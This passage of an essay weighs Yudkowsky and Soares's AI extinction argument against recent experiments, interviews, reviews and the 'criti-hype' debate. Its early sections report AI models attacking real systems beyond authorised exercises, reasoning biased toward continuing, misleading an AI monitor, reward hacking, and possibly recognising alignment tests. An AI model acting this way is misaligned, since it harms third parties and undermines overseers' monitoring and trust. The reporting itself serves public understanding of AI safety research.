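They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models did so in 0% to 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

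These experiments give Yudkowsky and Soares the kind of evidence that Barnett and colleagues said they lacked. The book's argument implies that a model's answers about right and wrong are a poor guide to what it will do under pressure to succeed, and this was true of Mythos 5. The result was less clear for some other models. Several attacked after saying that a real person would be harmed, but the gap between their answers and their actions mostly closed when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

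The attack does not support the rest of the second premise. Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had set it, by means AISI had not approved. The attack showed the same persistence Soares saw in o1, with worse consequences, but no sign that the model had a strange goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity exercises and do not claim that the behaviour extends to other work.

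### Anthropic's four incidents

A month before AISI published its investigation, Anthropic assessed four incidents of its own. In each, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real systems.

The models behaved differently. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Another model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, wrongly concluded that it had access to a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the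 company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In July Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, and it now thinks Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. The superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares fear would conceal its aims, whereas these models did not hide their reasoning or actions.

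The incidents also bear on Kraus's hopes for monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews actions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. So cheap AI monitors can work, but a model can mislead them without trying to, by giving a mistaken account of what it is doing.

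Unlike Sable's makers, Anthropic investigated and published its findings, but it was slow to notice the fourth incident. That incident dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it.

### Whether better training helps

When Anthropic recreated the exercise in simulation, its later models behaved better. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were taking an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the test.

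An experiment on training provides more direct evidence. Anthropic had built exercises in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more of these exercises. It then scored the copy for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the version that Anthropic released scored about 4.1. The scenarios were not part of the training, so the improvement carried over to situations the model had not practised.

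Bad behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other tasks. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted. In a simplified simulation of an earlier attack on the AI company Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so in any run.

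Both results support Barnett and colleagues' view that what developers train for strongly affects what they get, and that developers can find faults and reduce them. The history of Mythos 5 gives less reason to expect that they will. Anthropic trained one version with early exercises of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable, and it now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Its pre-release tests had shown only a small difference between the two versions and had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

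Anthropic thinks current training can probably fix the faults it found, but it says robustly aligning extremely powerful models is an unsolved problem. Better scores in simulated exercises cannot show whether that problem has been solved, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect the fatal failure to come from a system with options that no current model has.

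## The press tour, the reviews and the hype thesis

No test on current models can settle Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, so they have to win people over by explaining it. In *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), an article published the month before the book, Soares said he was much more focused on "awareness raising" than on research. The press tour ran through September and October 2025 and included technology reporters, foreign policy analysts, popular podcasters and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon, who had Soares on his show.

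### The interviews

Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, published an interview with Yudkowsky and Soares on 12 September. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," Yudkowsky told him. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, found no room for compromise in the book, since even Safe Superintelligence, a company started by the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever, would have to shut down. He thought the scenario "probably very unlikely" and complained that there was no way to disprove it. He also suspected that the models' unpredictability was more a weakness than a danger, since it kept companies from using them for anything very important. Companies have since trusted models with large software projects, so this point is now less reassuring.

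The podcaster Sam Harris released *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025), a conversation with Yudkowsky and Soares, on 16 September, the day the book came out. It covered why many prominent people in technology remain sceptical and why his guests believe that superintelligence would necessarily end humanity.

Soares then went on Jon Bateman's podcast for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Bateman was friendly and called the book remarkable, but they spent much of the 25 September episode, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), on whether a ban could work. Bateman asked why society could not treat an escaped AI like a cartel or a terrorist group, and send the police and intelligence services after it. Soares conceded that people might recover from some early losses of control, but he doesn't expect them to act competently. He said that people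 assured MIRI years ago that only trained gatekeepers would ever talk to a powerful AI, but companies then put their models on the internet as soon as they could.

Bateman also pointed out that many AI researchers accept the danger but not the proposed halt. Soares replied that nobody would keep a bridge open for its benefits if it had a 25% chance of collapsing. He thinks many of these researchers would welcome a halt but don't believe one is possible, though he is inferring this from what they leave unsaid.

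When asked whether a freeze would leave the United States ahead, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom, Soares answered that halting the race for superintelligence would not take away ChatGPT, self-driving cars or specialised medical AI. He said other countries could catch up to that level, and the United States could let them use its chips remotely. He admitted that governments had little interest in a treaty, which he thought was because policymakers had seen only chatbots. He cited the international ban on ozone-destroying chemicals as a precedent.

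Bateman had taken part in talks on limiting cyberattacks, which often stall over enforcement, and he asked what would happen if the country breaking the treaty had nuclear weapons. Soares said that states should first see that building a superintelligence is against their own interest, and that a treaty should provide for monitoring. The next step would be sabotage, as with Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Force would be the last resort. Bateman noted that Stuxnet had only bought time, and that the two countries later attacked Iran anyway. He suggested that a limited strike on a data centre might not lead to a wider war if the attacker clearly wanted nothing else. Soares agreed, though it would be optimistic to expect such restraint from North Korea.

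Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* interviewed Yudkowsky alone on 15 October. According to the show's description (Ezra's Bookshelf, *How Afraid of the A.I. Apocalypse Should We Be?*, 2025), many people Yudkowsky influenced now work for the companies racing to build superintelligence. Many listeners found him hard to follow, but some rationalists thought the interview was ideal for outsiders. Soares's conversation with Greenberg came out on 16 October.

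Soares also went on a podcast hosted by the forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova. In *Society is betting on AI*, they introduced him as wanting "a complete stop to AI development", which is broader than what he had described to Bateman. They proposed to ask him what everyone else was missing, which is a gentler question than whether he was right.

### What the reviewers judged

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the truth of the book's central claim as the only question that matters. Most reviewers also judged Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning and writing, and a reviewer who liked the claim, the reasoning or the writing often disliked one of the other two.

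A blogger's *Book Review* accepts the thesis but adds "probably" before "dies". Tom Whipple, science editor of *The Times*, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects the thesis, arguing that an extraordinary claim needs more than "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The Times Literary Supplement* that things were worrying, but not nearly as worrying as the book suggests.

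Others took no firm position. Steven Levy of *Wired* thought the scenarios were too bizarre to be true but was not sure. David Shariatmadari, in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

Reviewers criticized the book's argument more than its thesis, even when they shared its worry. *Book Review*, from the AI news site Transformer, agrees that companies must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe. But its reviewer thought the book never properly explains why an AI with different goals would exterminate people, since people haven't exterminated monkeys. A reader fairly replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. In *The end is nigh*, a review for *The Spectator*,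 James Ball (2025) complained that the book doesn't explain how AI would become superintelligent or show why safeguards would fail.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more impressed. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares made excellent use of recent events as examples, whereas Transformer's reviewer wanted far more of the recent evidence. Aaronson expected practical bottlenecks to slow an AI takeover, but he thought a reader who agreed with only a quarter of the book would still want governments to be more cautious.

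Reviewers' opinions of the prose had little to do with their opinions of the thesis. Transformer's reviewer, who wanted the book to succeed, called the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* called the book "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". Aaronson found the parables charming, while James Ball compared them to a school play about road safety. Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, likened reading the book to being stuck with annoying students on their first mushroom trip.

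Several reviewers objected to the remedy. According to Transformer, the book calls for an international authority to monitor any cluster of more than eight of 2024's best chips, half the limit in the online draft treaty, and for a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI techniques. The reviewer understood why people with Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs would ask for this, but thought the two had not justified these particular measures. Ball thought that threatening military strikes over AI research could start a nuclear war that would itself wipe out humanity.

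### Doom as an advertisement

Other critics focus more on who gains from the book. Castor and Gerard had already suspected in 2023 that Altman's warnings served OpenAI. The science writer Adam Becker extended that suspicion to Yudkowsky and Soares in "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", his review for *The Atlantic* on 19 September 2025. Becker wrote that they "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims", but he called them earnest and said they were not grifters.

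Becker makes the wider case in his book *More Everything Forever*. In *Book Review*, Dave Karpf says it documents how thinkers such as Yudkowsky support billionaires including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the investor Peter Thiel, and are supported by them. Becker and Karpf later recorded a conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his written highlights, *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf compares rationalism's place in Silicon Valley to Scientology's in Hollywood. He thinks the book's basic fault is that it never properly defines intelligence. Most of the highlights are about the book's reasoning and tone, and they offer no evidence that anyone profits from it.

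Gareth Watkins's *New Statesman* review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (2025), argues more from Yudkowsky's connections. Thiel gave MIRI early funding, Musk and the singer Grimes bonded over a joke about Roko's basilisk, and Altman suggested that Yudkowsky deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. Watkins calls Yudkowsky a key source of the ideas behind an industry that is keeping the US economy out of recession. He also thinks Yudkowsky's real subject is death, and quotes him on his grief for a brother who died at 19. None of this shows that warnings about AI help to sell it.

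In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning of a high chance that AI would escape human control and cause extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, backed him and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Richard Seymour called these warnings "criti-hype" in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the fullest statement of the hype mechanism. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour thinks criti-hype draws investment to AI, though he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

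Other writers made related charges that month. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Kat Tenbarge (2026) wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) argued instead that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's present harms worse. He also defended Coxon against what he called lies about his career.

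### Ties to founders and funders

These criticisms tend to conflate three claims: that Yudkowsky and Soares had ties to the industry's founders and funders, that their warnings helped the industry, and that they intend to help it.

Yudkowsky and MIRI have well-documented ties to the founders of AI companies. Transformer reports that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Thiel, who became their first major backer. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an avid reader of Yudkowsky when young. Dario Amodei, who later founded Anthropic, was an early follower of the movements Yudkowsky helped to start, and in October 2013 he and Yudkowsky took part in a long debate about MIRI's strategy. Soares told Bateman that MIRI had talked to some founders before they started their companies, often giving advice that the founders ignored.

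Thiel's money is weaker evidence than Watkins makes it seem. Watkins himself says Yudkowsky's institute was founded to create a superhuman AI, so an early donor was not necessarily paying for warnings about AI. He also quotes Thiel as saying that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", which is nearly the opposite of the book's position.

### Whether the warnings helped

Yudkowsky probably did help the industry get started. Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI and had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) The second remark was partly a taunt, and DeepMind might have found another investor. But Aaronson, who admires Yudkowsky, also thinks one can argue that Yudkowsky sped up what he feared by bringing it to the attention of people like Musk.

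Fear of AI also gave founders a reason to build it. Seymour notes that worry about AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Bateman told Soares that Altman had said he had to build AI because he didn't trust Google with it, and that Musk had said someone else would build it if he didn't. This is the best evidence that talk of doom has served AI companies, although it concerns their founders more than their customers. The book rejects the founders' reasoning, arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone no matter who built it.

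There is much less evidence that warnings of extinction bring in sales or investment today. Seymour points out that the warnings have not hurt business, but business could have boomed without them. Yudkowsky gave Klein a simpler explanation for the spending. According to HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025), he said that companies were putting $500 billion into data centres because they hoped to charge employers $2,000 a month for AI that does the work of staff, not to sell subscriptions at $20 a month. An investor can believe in that plan without thinking about extinction.

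One of the AI industry's allies thinks the warnings harm it. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Donald Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) explains in the *Fortune* article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She traces more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. It replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them.

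Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This is weak evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in many ways besides what Moskovitz funds. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. He added that a risk shouldn't be dismissed because rich people agree it is serious, which is also a good reply to Watkins. Open Philanthropy has also funded alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so not all of the money goes to opposing the industry.

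Sacks and Seymour could both be partly right if the same warning excites investors and puts off voters. But Sacks had good reason to welcome free advertising for AI, and he attacked the warnings instead. That counts against the simple version of the hype thesis, even though he has not shown that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

### Whether they mean to help

Bateman told Soares that many people think the companies' talk of superintelligence is public relations. Soares answered that MIRI had started working on the problem before many of the companies existed, and that leading scientists outside the companies were worried too. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) makes this case at greater length. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human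 power. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn people about it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares when he quit OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Yann LeCun, by contrast, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried.

Alexander has long been close to Yudkowsky's circle and helped to write *AI 2027*, an alarming forecast, so he is not a neutral judge. But his evidence about motive is good. He concludes that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false", which seems right for Yudkowsky and Soares. This does not rebut Becker or Seymour, who accept that the people giving the warnings are sincere but object to the warnings' effect.

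No critic discussed here offers evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares want to help AI companies. The halt the two men demand would end the central project of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Soares told Bateman that a halt would cut into the companies' potential profits.
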